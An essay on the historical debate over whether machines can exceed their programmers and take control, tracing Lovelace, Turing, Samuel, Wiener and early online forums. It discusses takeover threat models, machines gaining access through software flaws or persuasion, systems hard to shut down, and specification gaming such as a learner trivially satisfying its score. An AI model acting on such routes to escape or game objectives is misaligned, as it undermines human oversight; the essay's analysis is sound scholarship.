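# Can an AI exceed its programmers? The public debate about AI takeover from the first online forums to 2026

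## What the objection says and what would refute it

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over decisions or resources, and people can no longer take that control back. People have warned of this since the early decades of computing, and a standard answer from the same period is that it cannot happen because a machine does only what its programmers put into it. In May 2000, Jonathan Desp's notice *Online Book About Nano/AI* appeared on Slashdot, a news site where programmers argued in the comments. A commenter called ahknight wrote below it that technology "will always only be as smart as those who made it, never smarter". Another commenter asked whether this meant that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov, played better than he did. A third pointed out that, by the same reasoning, aeroplanes, cranes and adding machines could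 not exist.

The programming objection is that AI takeover is impossible because a machine can do no more than its programmers put into it. It contains three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

### The three claims

The ability claim is that a machine cannot be more capable than the people who made it. An adding machine refutes the strict version, because it outperforms its makers at one task. Defenders of the claim usually mean something broader by "smart", namely the ability to handle unfamiliar problems in many fields. The broader version is also the one that matters for takeover, since a machine could not take control of a country through skill at arithmetic alone. A system would refute this version if it outperformed its makers across a wide range of intellectual work, including problems whose answers they did not have.

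The aims claim is that a machine has only the purposes its programmers gave it. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, made it in the same thread, writing that for the foreseeable future systems would do what some human had programmed them to do. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel had put it more carefully in *Science* in 1960, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces. Samuel wrote that any intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from these by the programmer's rules.

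The words "in advance" make the aims claim testable. A system would refute it by steadily pursuing an end that its makers neither specified nor wanted, and that is not a step towards anything they did specify. "Purpose" here means only a pattern in behaviour, in which the system goes round obstacles to reach the same result. One strange output would not be enough, because Samuel made an exception for malfunctions. If a defender replies that the purpose must have been somewhere in the code or the data all along, and counts that as the programmer's purpose, then no observation could refute the claim, and it no longer gives anyone a reason to feel safe.

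The access claim, that a machine cannot gain privileges or resources that people did not grant it, is the easiest to test. Because it allows no exceptions, refuting it takes only one well-documented case of a system reading, changing or running something that no person had authorised it to touch.

Even if one of these claims is true, it does not prove that takeover is impossible. If machines have only their programmers' purposes, the danger depends largely on who the programmers are. A commenter asked Kaminsky whom he meant by "us" when he wrote that machines are "made by us". Machines no cleverer than their makers could still outnumber them, and people could give a system everything it needed. Refuting all three claims would remove an argument that takeover is impossible, but it would not show that takeover is likely.

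### Four replies

The replies that recur over the following decades come down to four.

The surprise reply, which answers the ability claim, is that a program's code can determine consequences its author does not foresee. The literal-obedience reply is that the aims claim is true but not reassuring, because a machine that does exactly what it was told may do something its makers did not want. The learning reply, which bears on both ability and aims, is that data and feedback shaped a trained system's behaviour, and no programmer wrote it. The access reply is that a system can gain access through software flaws, by persuading people, or because people hand it over.

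### Fixed by the code, unknown to the author

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so its code and input together determine everything it does. The same is true of a program that uses random numbers if those numbers are counted as input. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, was therefore right to tell readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it".

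The conclusions could still be better than the author's own, because the author may not know all the consequences of what he wrote. The opposite view assumes that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it takes in the fact. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called this assumption a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. He added that anyone who believes it will see no value in merely working out the consequences.

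Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show the point completely. The programmer writes down the rules: two players take turns on nine squares, and three in a line wins. The programmer also writes a search procedure. From the current position, the program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends. It scores each finished game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backwards from these scores. If it is the program's turn, a position gets the highest value among the positions one move later. If it is the opponent's turn, it gets the lowest. The program plays a move that leads to a position with the highest value.

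There are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board, and fewer actual games, because many end early. An ordinary computer can work through them in seconds. The resulting program never loses. The empty board is worth 0 for either side. Whenever the position is worth 0 or more on the program's turn, some move keeps it at 0 or more, and no reply can lower it, because the calculation already allows for the opponent's best reply. The final position is therefore worth at least 0, which means a draw or a win.

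The author has no such guarantee. Suppose he plays noughts. Crosses take a corner, he takes the centre, and crosses take the opposite corner. He loses if he now takes a third corner, which looks natural, because crosses must block in the last corner, and that block also gives them two lines that each need one more cross. He can stop only one. In the same position, the program calculates that both free corners are worth −1 and all four side squares are worth 0, so it plays a side. Nobody wrote a rule for this position, and the author need never have noticed the trap.

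The objection that the author could have worked all this out on paper with enough patience is true for this game, but it confuses what he can do with what he could do given unlimited time. The gap between the two grows very fast as games get more complex. A common estimate for the number of lines of play in chess is about 10 to the power of 123, which is too many for even a computer to search. Chess programs search part of the way ahead and estimate the rest, so they can't guarantee perfect play and can lose. But nothing in this method limits them to the author's level, which is why the question about Deep Blue's programmers was a good one.

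The example refutes the strict ability claim and goes no further. A program that is unbeatable at noughts and crosses can do nothing else.

### The argument from information

There is a more sophisticated version of the objection. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in", Samuel wrote, and the remark has an exact mathematical counterpart. Let K(x) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print x and stop. Mathematicians call this the Kolmogorov complexity of x; in plain words, it is the length of the shortest complete description. Then

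K(output) ≤ K(program, input) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the program or the input. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the program and the input can describe the output by handing over both and adding "run this on that", and c covers the cost of the added instruction. Marcus Hutter gives a close variant in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) up to a constant, and comments that transforming x does not increase its information content.

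The theorem is true, and it does look like the programming objection written in symbols, but K measures only length of description. The search program for noughts and crosses might be a few hundred characters long, and it could print a table of its chosen move in every position, several thousand in all. Running the program produces the table, so the table's K can exceed the program's only by a constant. If a second table is filled in by rolling dice to choose among the legal moves, almost certainly no description of it is much shorter than the table itself, so its K is higher. By this measure the second table contains more information than the first, even though it plays terribly.

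Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, argues that algorithmic information is best understood as a measure of randomness, and that it is highest for something as disorganised as a sequence of coin tosses. The second million digits of pi look random, but a small program can print them, slowly. Bennett proposed a different quantity, logical depth, which is roughly the number of computing steps in the most plausible history of an object. Whether those digits of pi are deep in this sense remained unproven. The noughts-and-crosses search adds this kind of computing work to the rules of the game, and K does not measure it.

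Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games. The rules and the learning procedure are both short, but they produced megabytes of learned numbers and stronger play than any human's. The inequality still holds, since "run AlphaZero" is a short description of the result. But it treats a procedure and its result as equivalent, which is true only for someone with unlimited computing power. Anyone else needs thousands of hours on specialised chips to get from one to the other.

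A related argument holds that a model that imitates human writing can at best match the humans who wrote it. This argument also has a mathematical basis, because no model can predict data better, on average, than the process that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues tested what a model must learn to predict that well. They generated sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, using a table of the probabilities with which one symbol follows another. They then gave a language model the sequences and an incomplete copy of the table. To predict the next symbol, the model had to use the entries it had and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. It learned to do both, and its score matched the theoretical best. The program that generated the sequences never estimated anything, because it had the whole table.

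The paper borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the murderer's name in a detective story, a reader has to solve the case, but the novelist may have chosen the murderer before writing the story. The toy experiment shows that learning to predict a source can require a skill the source never used, but it does not establish that any particular model has overtaken its human sources.

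The bound also fits the ability claim poorly because the "input" to a system that learned from a large library of text includes the library. Even if K were a ceiling on ability, that ceiling would depend on everything in the library, which is far more than any one programmer knows.

### Two pictures of the machine

People often use the literal-obedience reply and the learning reply side by side, although they rest on different pictures of what a machine is.

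The literal-obedience reply depends on a machine following its code exactly. Suppose the noughts-and-crosses program is changed to score a loss as −1 and every other result as 0. Its author wants it to win, but has told it only not to lose. Without malfunctioning, it may now leave a winning square empty, because a draw counts for as much as a win. In the comment that stated the aims claim, Kaminsky described a more worrying case, in which security systems are so good at preventing unauthorised shutdown that their rightful users would struggle to turn them off.

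The learning reply depends on there being a machine whose behaviour nobody wrote. Training automatically adjusts the numbers in a model, called weights, so that its outputs score better on examples or tasks. The weights determine what the trained model does. People choose the examples and write the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not set each weight themselves, and they generally cannot tell from the weights what the model will do. One commenter in the thread under Desp's notice gave Kaminsky this reply, using an unsourced story about a network that had learned to detect shadows when its makers wanted it to detect tanks.

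A machine can follow its code exactly even if nobody wrote its behaviour. In 1950 Turing asked how a machine's rules could change if they already describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes lesser rules that hold only for a time, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. In a modern system, the computer exactly follows a fixed program that does arithmetic with the weights, and learning changes the weights. A writer in The American Scholar insists that a computer still does only "whatever we know how to order it to do", since every instruction ends up as elementary operations on bits. This describes the arithmetic correctly but doesn't address where the weights came from or what they make the system do.

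The two replies need different evidence. Someone who makes the literal-obedience reply accepts that the aim came from people, and must point to an instruction or scoring rule that the unwanted result satisfies. Using the learning reply against the aims claim means denying that the aim came from people, which requires evidence of behaviour that departs from what they specified. An unwanted result that satisfies what people specified is no evidence that a system has aims of its own.

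### What a system may do and what it can do

The access claim depends on the difference between lacking permission to do something and being unable to do it. In ordinary speech, "It can't read that file" may mean either.

A privilege is a permission to read, change or run something, enforced by a computer system. According to a note under *privilege* in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), privileges represent "the authorized behavior of a subject", which an authority defines in policy or rules. NIST similarly treats authorisation as a right or permission to use a resource. These definitions cover what a program may do, but what it can do depends on the software that enforces the rules, and a security flaw makes an action possible although the rules forbid it. A sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to confine what a program can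 affect, can fail in the same way, because people choose its restrictions and other programs, which have their own faults, enforce them.

If a privilege is by definition something that people grant, then it is trivially true that no machine can hold one they did not grant. But a machine might still gain access without the privilege, just as a burglar with a copied key can enter a house he has no right to be in. The access claim offers protection only if it means that no system can in practice reach what its rules put off limits.

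A program that gets in through a software flaw does so without anyone's consent, so it counts against that claim more clearly than one that persuades an employee to let it in. The employee did grant access, and whether this counts against the claim depends on whether they had the authority to do so and understood the request. People may also hand over access because it is useful to them, which does not contradict the claim. A company that lets an AI system run its payments has granted every privilege involved, but could still find a year later that it no longer has the staff or the knowledge to take them back.

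## Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel, 1843–1960

### Note G

The sentence people quote most often for the programming objection dates from 1843, about a century before the electronic computer. That year the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She added seven notes of her own and opened the last, Note G, with a warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. People overrate a new thing at first, she wrote, and then undervalue it when they discover their mistake. The engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing", and it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wrote that it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate one, and that its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

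Lovelace still thought highly of the machine. Much of Note G is a step-by-step plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in many branches of mathematics. In Note A she suggested that the engine might compose music if someone could put the rules of harmony into a suitable form. She was writing about one machine, which existed only on paper, and she didn't want its admirers to exaggerate its powers. She did not discuss whether a machine could be dangerous.

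Her sentence could mean that the engine can carry out any procedure people can spell out, which is high praise, or that it can do only what people can spell out. The objection depends on the second reading. Turing pointed out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that the word "only" is not in her sentence, but he admitted in a BBC talk the next year that the rest of the passage makes it tempting to add the word.

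In that talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing accepted the limit in part, agreeing that a machine can do only what people order it to do, since anything else would be a fault. But he argued that people can give an order without knowing what will result, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. This is partly a choice about how to use the word "originate", and someone could reasonably choose differently, but the point about orders does not depend on it. Lovelace's sentence requires only that people know how to order a search, which they can do without knowing what it will find.

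### Turing's pupil and his child machine

Turing had first answered the objection in 1948, in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that went unpublished in his lifetime. The last objection on his list was that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects its creator's. He compared this to crediting a teacher with his pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased with his methods, but he would not claim a discovery unless he had told the pupil about it, and he could have foreseen it only in broad outline.

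The comparison counters the ability claim, since pupils do overtake their teachers. Its weakness is that a teacher does not build a pupil's brain, whereas a programmer seems to supply everything.

Turing's 1950 paper has a section on what he called Lady Lovelace's Objection. One version of it is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had made a mistake in a hurried calculation. This is weak evidence, because a man who forgets how he wired a circuit will also be surprised by it, and his surprise comes from his own mistake. Turing's stronger point is that nobody grasps all the consequences of a set of rules on first reading them.

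Later in the paper, Turing illustrated the objection by comparing the machine to a struck piano string. A person gives it an idea, and it responds and then falls silent. He then compared it to an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor). A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. If each idea prompts k further ideas on average, one idea eventually leads to 1 + k + k² + … ideas, counting itself. The total is 2 for k = 0.5 and 10 for k = 0.9, and it has no limit for k = 1 or more. Turing thought most human minds were below this threshold and a few above it, and he asked whether a machine could be above it too. The comparison makes it easier to believe that a small input can have a large result, but it gives no reason to expect this of any actual machine. Turing acknowledged this, describing the passage as a recitation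 tending to produce belief.

Turing's practical proposal was to write a simple program, which he called a child machine, and educate it. He guessed that a program able to pass for a human in conversation might need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, so he thought educating a simpler program would be quicker. The teacher would send it reward signals, which would make the behaviour just before them more likely to recur, and punishment signals, which would make it less likely. He had taught one small machine a few things this way, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

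He also predicted that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This is the learning reply, and it repairs the comparison with the pupil because the programmer no longer supplies everything. It is much weaker against the aims claim, because in Turing's scheme a person still decides what to reward, and he did not argue that the machine would come to pursue anything else.

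Turing made his strongest prediction in another BBC talk of 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Once machines had begun to think, he said, they would probably soon surpass human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. Turing inferred control from ability, without explaining why the machines would want control (the aims claim) or how they would get it (the access claim). In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he mentioned a safeguard, turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought people would feel humbled even if it worked.

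In that second talk he called the danger remote "but not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all it would almost certainly be within a thousand years. *Mocking AI Panic* runs the two talks together, which makes the sentence about control look like part of a forecast with a date. It is also unclear how much alarm he meant to express. In a study of the broadcasts, Gonçalves suggests that Turing was utopian in outlook and imagined that machines learning from their own experience would help to distribute power.

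### A program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel of IBM built a learning machine in his spare time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he explained that he chose checkers (draughts) because its rules are simple, yet nobody knew a procedure that guaranteed a win or a draw. He estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices and would take 10²¹ centuries for a machine that considered three choices every billionth of a second.

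His program therefore could not play every line to its end, as a program for noughts and crosses can. It looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and went further when a capture was pending, because a position in the middle of an exchange is hard to judge. At the end of each line it usually had no win or loss to record, so it scored the position with a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

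Each f is a number measuring one feature of the board, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other, and each w is that feature's weight. The program then worked backwards from these scores to choose its move, as the noughts-and-crosses program does.

Samuel wrote a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, along with a separate count of the pieces. He did not set the weight of each feature, or even specify whether having more of it was good or bad. The program learned this from play. A score based on looking ahead is more reliable than one based only on the current board, and with perfect weights the two would agree. So the program saved its score for each position and, a move later, compared it with the score it got by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta and treated it as the error in the earlier score.

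Here is one adjustment with invented numbers and only three features.

| Feature | Weight | Value in the earlier position | Value at the end of the look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece advantage | 10 (fixed) | 0 | +1 |
| Mobility | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Control of the centre | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **2** | **10** |

Delta is 10 − 2 = +8, so the earlier position was better than it had looked. The program should therefore give more weight to mobility, which had raised the score, and less to control of the centre, which had lowered it. If the program changes these weights to 3 and 1, the earlier position scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, which is closer to 10. Samuel's program calculated its new weights less directly. It kept a running record of the correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta, and calculated the weights from these correlations. If a correlation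 was negative, it reversed the feature's sign.

Samuel held the piece-advantage term constant, so the program never altered it. If he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would only have made it better at "give-away" checkers. He described the sign as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

The other reason is in a footnote. The program adjusted its weights so that early scores would agree with later ones, and it could have achieved perfect agreement by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, without getting any better at checkers. Including a term tied to the actual goal of the game prevented this.

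For practice the program played against itself. One version, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each move, and another, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost a few times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, because Alpha was presumably on the wrong track. In the first seven of 28 test games Alpha won three and played extremely badly. By the third group of seven, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end Samuel thought it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. It still could not use two kings to beat a lone king in a double corner.

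Samuel wrote in the abstract that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who had written its program. The tests he described in detail are less impressive, consisting largely of self-play and the verdicts of amateurs. But others also reported that he lost to his program. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that it beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period. He added that Samuel was no expert and that with some instruction and practice he could win again. In the same year Burck told readers of *Fortune* that it "now consistently beats him". The two accounts differ on who was ahead by then, but either is enough to refute the strict ability claim.

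Samuel supplied the rules, the search, the fixed term and the list of features. He chose not to add standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play, and he did not know the right weights. But he had found no satisfactory way to make the program invent features. It discovered how to combine his ideas in one game, checkers, which does not refute the broader ability claim.

### Wiener's warning

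Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought Samuel's result had consequences far beyond checkers. He lectured on the subject in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed the lecture on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener rejected the opinion of "the man in the street" that nothing can come out of a machine which has not gone into it. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from that opinion, that a machine must always remain open to human interference, which led them to laugh at Butler's prediction that machines would take over.

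Wiener's argument from learning relied on game-playing programs. He wrote that checkers machines could show marked superiority over their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Samuel's figure was 8 or 10 hours, and Wiener did not explain the difference, but it does not affect his argument. His next claim, that such machines "most definitely escape" from the completely effective control of their maker, is more questionable, because a machine can beat its maker at checkers and still be under his control. Samuel could not foresee the program's moves or beat it, but he could stop it, restore an earlier set of weights by hand, or change the sign that defined its task.

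Wiener's argument from speed applies even to machines that are not clever. He granted that people could perhaps always understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but argued that this might take them longer than the machine took to act, in which case their criticism would come too late to matter. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

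This is a serious answer to anyone who finds it reassuring that a program's code fixes its results in advance. Being able to work out a consequence in a year does a programmer little good if the machine reaches it in a minute. People can slow a machine down or make it wait for approval, but they have to decide to do so beforehand and give up some of the speed they bought it for.

His third argument, the literal-obedience reply, comes from folklore. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he does not know how to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that a learning machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted. He warned that people who start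 a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He had held this view for at least a decade. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, quotes a rejected article he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what people asked, not what they ought to have asked.

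Wiener came close to attacking the aims claim itself only once. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a dull Roman master. But the Greek had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener did not show where a machine would get such wishes.

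### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in a letter-length piece that he called a refutation. He agreed that machines exceed their designers in some ways, noting that a car travels faster than its designer can run and that accident records prove it is dangerous. But he denied that a machine could be original in the sense Wiener intended, or that it could exceed human intelligence. Today in Science History quotes him as writing that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". Pessimists Archive gives the full sentence, in which he also wrote that, "Wiener to the contrary", nothing comes out which has not been put in.

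He also expected machines to rewrite their own rules and design better machines. But he maintained that they would do neither until someone had instructed them how to proceed, and that the process would never produce a will, however far it went. In his view, anyone who disagreed had to either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Some of his colleagues readily accepted the second option. According to Burck, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first theorem-proving programs, argued that a human being is no more and no less determinate than a computer. The dilemma is therefore a problem only for people who already share Samuel's view of the human will.

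Samuel's reply also leaves most of Wiener's argument unanswered. In Wiener's examples, the bottle factory has no will and serves only its owner's purposes, and the broom obeys its orders. Wiener accepted that the intentions in these cases were human and argued that this was no protection, so Samuel did not answer him by repeating that a machine's intentions are its programmer's. Samuel's own footnote describes the same problem on a small scale. His method told the program to make its scores agree, which it could have done by counting the squares on the board, but he wanted it to play good checkers. He avoided the trap because he saw it in time. That counts in favour of careful programmers, but it also shows that an instruction can differ from its author's intention without any magic.

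Samuel allowed one possible exception. Some researchers hoped to connect many artificial neurons at random and train them with rewards and punishments. He conceded that nobody would know the internal connections of such a net or be able to predict its behaviour precisely, and that it might be dangerous. But the largest nets then possible were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and he put the question off. In 1964 he still thought researchers were about as likely to build a reasonable copy of the brain as every American was to have a heart attack on the same night. The exception turned out to matter more than his general rule, because later researchers did train very large networks, without needing to copy the brain.

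### Why Samuel took that side

Samuel's program beat him, yet he insisted that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in. According to Burck, he explained that the program won through perfect memory, accuracy and speed. It did in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would have taken a person years, and it used no technique that a person could not know. Samuel had also spent years making it work. He had watched it oscillate, be misled by its opponents' bad moves and give credit to the wrong positions, and he had corrected each fault himself. That experience may well have made it hard for him to think of the machine as anything but his own work.

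IBM had a commercial interest in the same conclusion, since it sold computers to businesses whose employees might fear the machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper article headed "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described it as a way of delegating problems that machines ought to handle. IBM's interest probably does not explain his opinion, because he held much the same one two decades later at Stanford.

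Samuel gave up the strict form of the ability claim but kept the broad form. He told Burck that to make machines which appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine". He thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent took a higher order of intelligence than the one being reproduced. His own program is evidence against this, because it found useful weights for features when he could not have told it how much weight each deserved. His view is plausible only if people have to write every rule themselves. He needed to understand how to learn checkers from experience, but he did not need to be better at checkers than the program. He never explained in his writing why the same should not hold for a wider range of skills.

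Samuel had a better case for his claim about aims. The program became stronger, changed its weights and replaced features on its list, but it kept playing to win pieces because he had fixed that sign. No machine in 1960 gave reason to think that a program would develop a different aim.

In March 1981 Samuel sent P. R. Masani, a mathematician at Pittsburgh, comments on a paper Wiener had written in 1952. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised the paper as level-headed but complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

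The paper Samuel was praising contains a position very like his own in 1960. In 1952 Wiener had thought that the machine was far simpler than the brain, that its dangers were those of human stupidity in material form, and that it had no independent will. In a set of alternative drafts, Samuel (1981) observed that chips with a million circuit elements were closing the gap in complexity, and he expected computers to enter many fields that Wiener had thought closed to them, but he called Wiener's conclusion about the will "still valid". By then Samuel had given up much of the ability claim but none of the aims claim. In another draft he accused those who shared Wiener's outlook of "flaying the computer for man's failings". This is close to what Wiener had said about the bottle factory, except that Wiener expected the failings to do more damage once a fast machine carried them out.

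### Other attitudes of the time

Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reviewed the wider arguments about machine intelligence in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, which Ptak (2011) dates to 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply. Armer did not expect to convert people who thought machine intelligence impossible, but he wanted them to tolerate research into it because he believed their hostility was holding the work back. Howard Campaigne, an analyst at the US National Security Agency, wrote in a paper quoted by Ptak that if people could build a thinking machine, they must do so as a matter of self-respect, just as they had to climb Everest.

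Burck found researchers still deeply divided in 1964, even about what they had already achieved. Simon expected computers to solve countless problems too ill-defined for people. Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that within thirty years computers would be smarter than humans in many ways, though only after very smart people had worked very long hours. The psychologist Ulric Neisser worried that machines would make social and military decisions without the many motives that guide human judgement. If they really thought as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people.

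David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, writing in *Science*, feared that people would hand such decisions over because a computer's answers look neat and come without hesitation. They also expected military systems to react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to decide. Neither danger requires a machine to outwit anyone or break into anything. Burck thought their case one-sided and expected competition to prevent the worst of it, at least in business. He argued that a company that left its judgement to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter rivals, which assumes that the rivals would not do the same.

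## The argument on mailing lists, Usenet and Slashdot, 1983–2001

### Who was writing

Samuel and Wiener had argued in *Science*, where an editor decided who took part. Computer networks opened the argument to anyone with an account, which in the early 1980s meant mostly researchers and students. On 25 April 1983 Ken Laws of SRI International, a research institute in California, sent the first issue of AIList, a digest of readers' emails about artificial intelligence. Laws (1983), in *AIList Digest V1 #1*, counted about 168 subscribers at places such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but could not count the people who read it on local bulletin boards. He invited anything from tutorials to "rampant speculation", although he suggested that "robotic mythology" might belong on SF-LOVERS, a list for science-fiction readers. Within two weeks he had linked the digest to net.ai, a discussion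 group on Usenet, a system of public message boards that computers copied to one another. Laws (1984) reported in *AIList Digest V2 #1* that the readership had kept growing all year.

Members of the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991, hoped that technology would free people from ageing and from the limits of the human brain, so many of them welcomed the idea of machines cleverer than people. They included economists, programmers and science-fiction writers, and they mostly signed their own names. Slashdot, which opened in 1997, had many more readers. They were rowdier, and many wrote under pseudonyms.

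The surviving record is uneven. Laws kept an archive of AIList from the first issue, but nobody archived the early years of the Extropians list. In the Slashdot thread under Desp's notice of May 2000, one reader complained that DejaNews, then the main searchable archive of Usenet, seemed to have dropped some postings about nanotechnology from around 1997, and another reader found copies on a different site. Two comments in that thread are missing because the users who posted them deleted their accounts. The surviving posts show which arguments people used, but not how many people held each view.

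### AIList and the endless loop

AIList started during an AI boom. In 1981 the Japanese government had announced a programme to build machines that could draw up to a billion logical inferences a second. According to an article published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, which supports journalists, a person drawing one inference a second would need about 30 years to check one second of such a machine's reasoning. If the machine took ten seconds over a decision, people would have to take the result on faith. This is Wiener's argument from speed, applied to a machine that a government now planned to build.

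The people who wrote to AIList were less easily impressed. In May 1983 a programmer on Usenet dismissed the idea that self-programming computers would put programmers out of work. He considered programming a creative art, and said that no AI project would replace a good programmer without first passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. He doubted that a computer would invent anything like the spreadsheet or the compiler within ten years, and that prediction proved correct. But he did not rule it out forever, and wrote that a machine that did all that would be intelligent.

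That autumn a contributor at Utah asked how to stop a learning program, or any program that modifies itself, from getting caught in an endless loop. *AIList Digest V1 #87* (Laws, 1983) printed several answers, most of them touching on the halting problem, which Turing had proved unsolvable in 1936. His result gives the surprise reply a mathematical basis. Suppose that a program H could examine any program and its input and always report correctly whether the program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then loops for ever if H reports "stops", and stops if H reports "loops". When D is given its own text, whichever answer H returns about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

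There is therefore no general method for determining from a program's code whether it will even finish. A programmer who can't foresee what his program will do may be lazy, or he may have run into a limit that no amount of work would remove.

Bob Warfield of Rice University pointed out that a real computer has finite memory and therefore a finite number of states. If it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will loop forever, and a second program could in principle check for this. He added that the number of states is very large. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits and so has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states. Calton Pu thought looping was the wrong question, because a program that needs a thousand years to find an answer is no more useful than one that never stops. He proposed measuring a program's progress against the resources it used.

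None of these contributors found it strange that a programmer might lose track of a program that rewrote itself. Their practical worry was that such a program would waste computer time.

### Cleverer than its makers

One form of the ability claim appeared on AIList, and people were still debating it on Slashdot sixteen years later. It relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could check. Gödel showed how to construct a statement of arithmetic that these rules can neither prove nor disprove. The statement amounts to "the rules do not prove this statement", so if the rules are consistent, it is true. The argument is that a person can see that the statement is true but a machine following the rules can't, so people will always be able to do something machines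 cannot.

In November 1983 an AIList reader returned from a conference on molecular computers and complained that the field was full of people who believed this argument. It appeared again on Slashdot in May 1999, after a user called weezer, in *The Emerging-Behavior Debate*, posted a link to a news story about robots whose behaviour surprised their designers. David Gould answered the argument with the sentence "Joseph O'Connor cannot consistently believe this sentence". If O'Connor believes it, he contradicts himself, and if he doesn't, he misses a truth. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, yet nobody would conclude that O'Connor is less intelligent than they are. The original argument also assumes that the person knows the rules are consistent. He may not know this for a complicated set of rules, and a machine given the same assumption could draw the same conclusion.

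Even a sound version would offer little protection against takeover, which does not depend on proving statements of this peculiar kind.

In the "never smarter" comment of May 2000, ahknight gave a simpler argument, writing that he would take the subject seriously "when you can pull intelligence out of nowhere". The reply about Deep Blue is the best answer to this, because we can say where the machine's strength came from.

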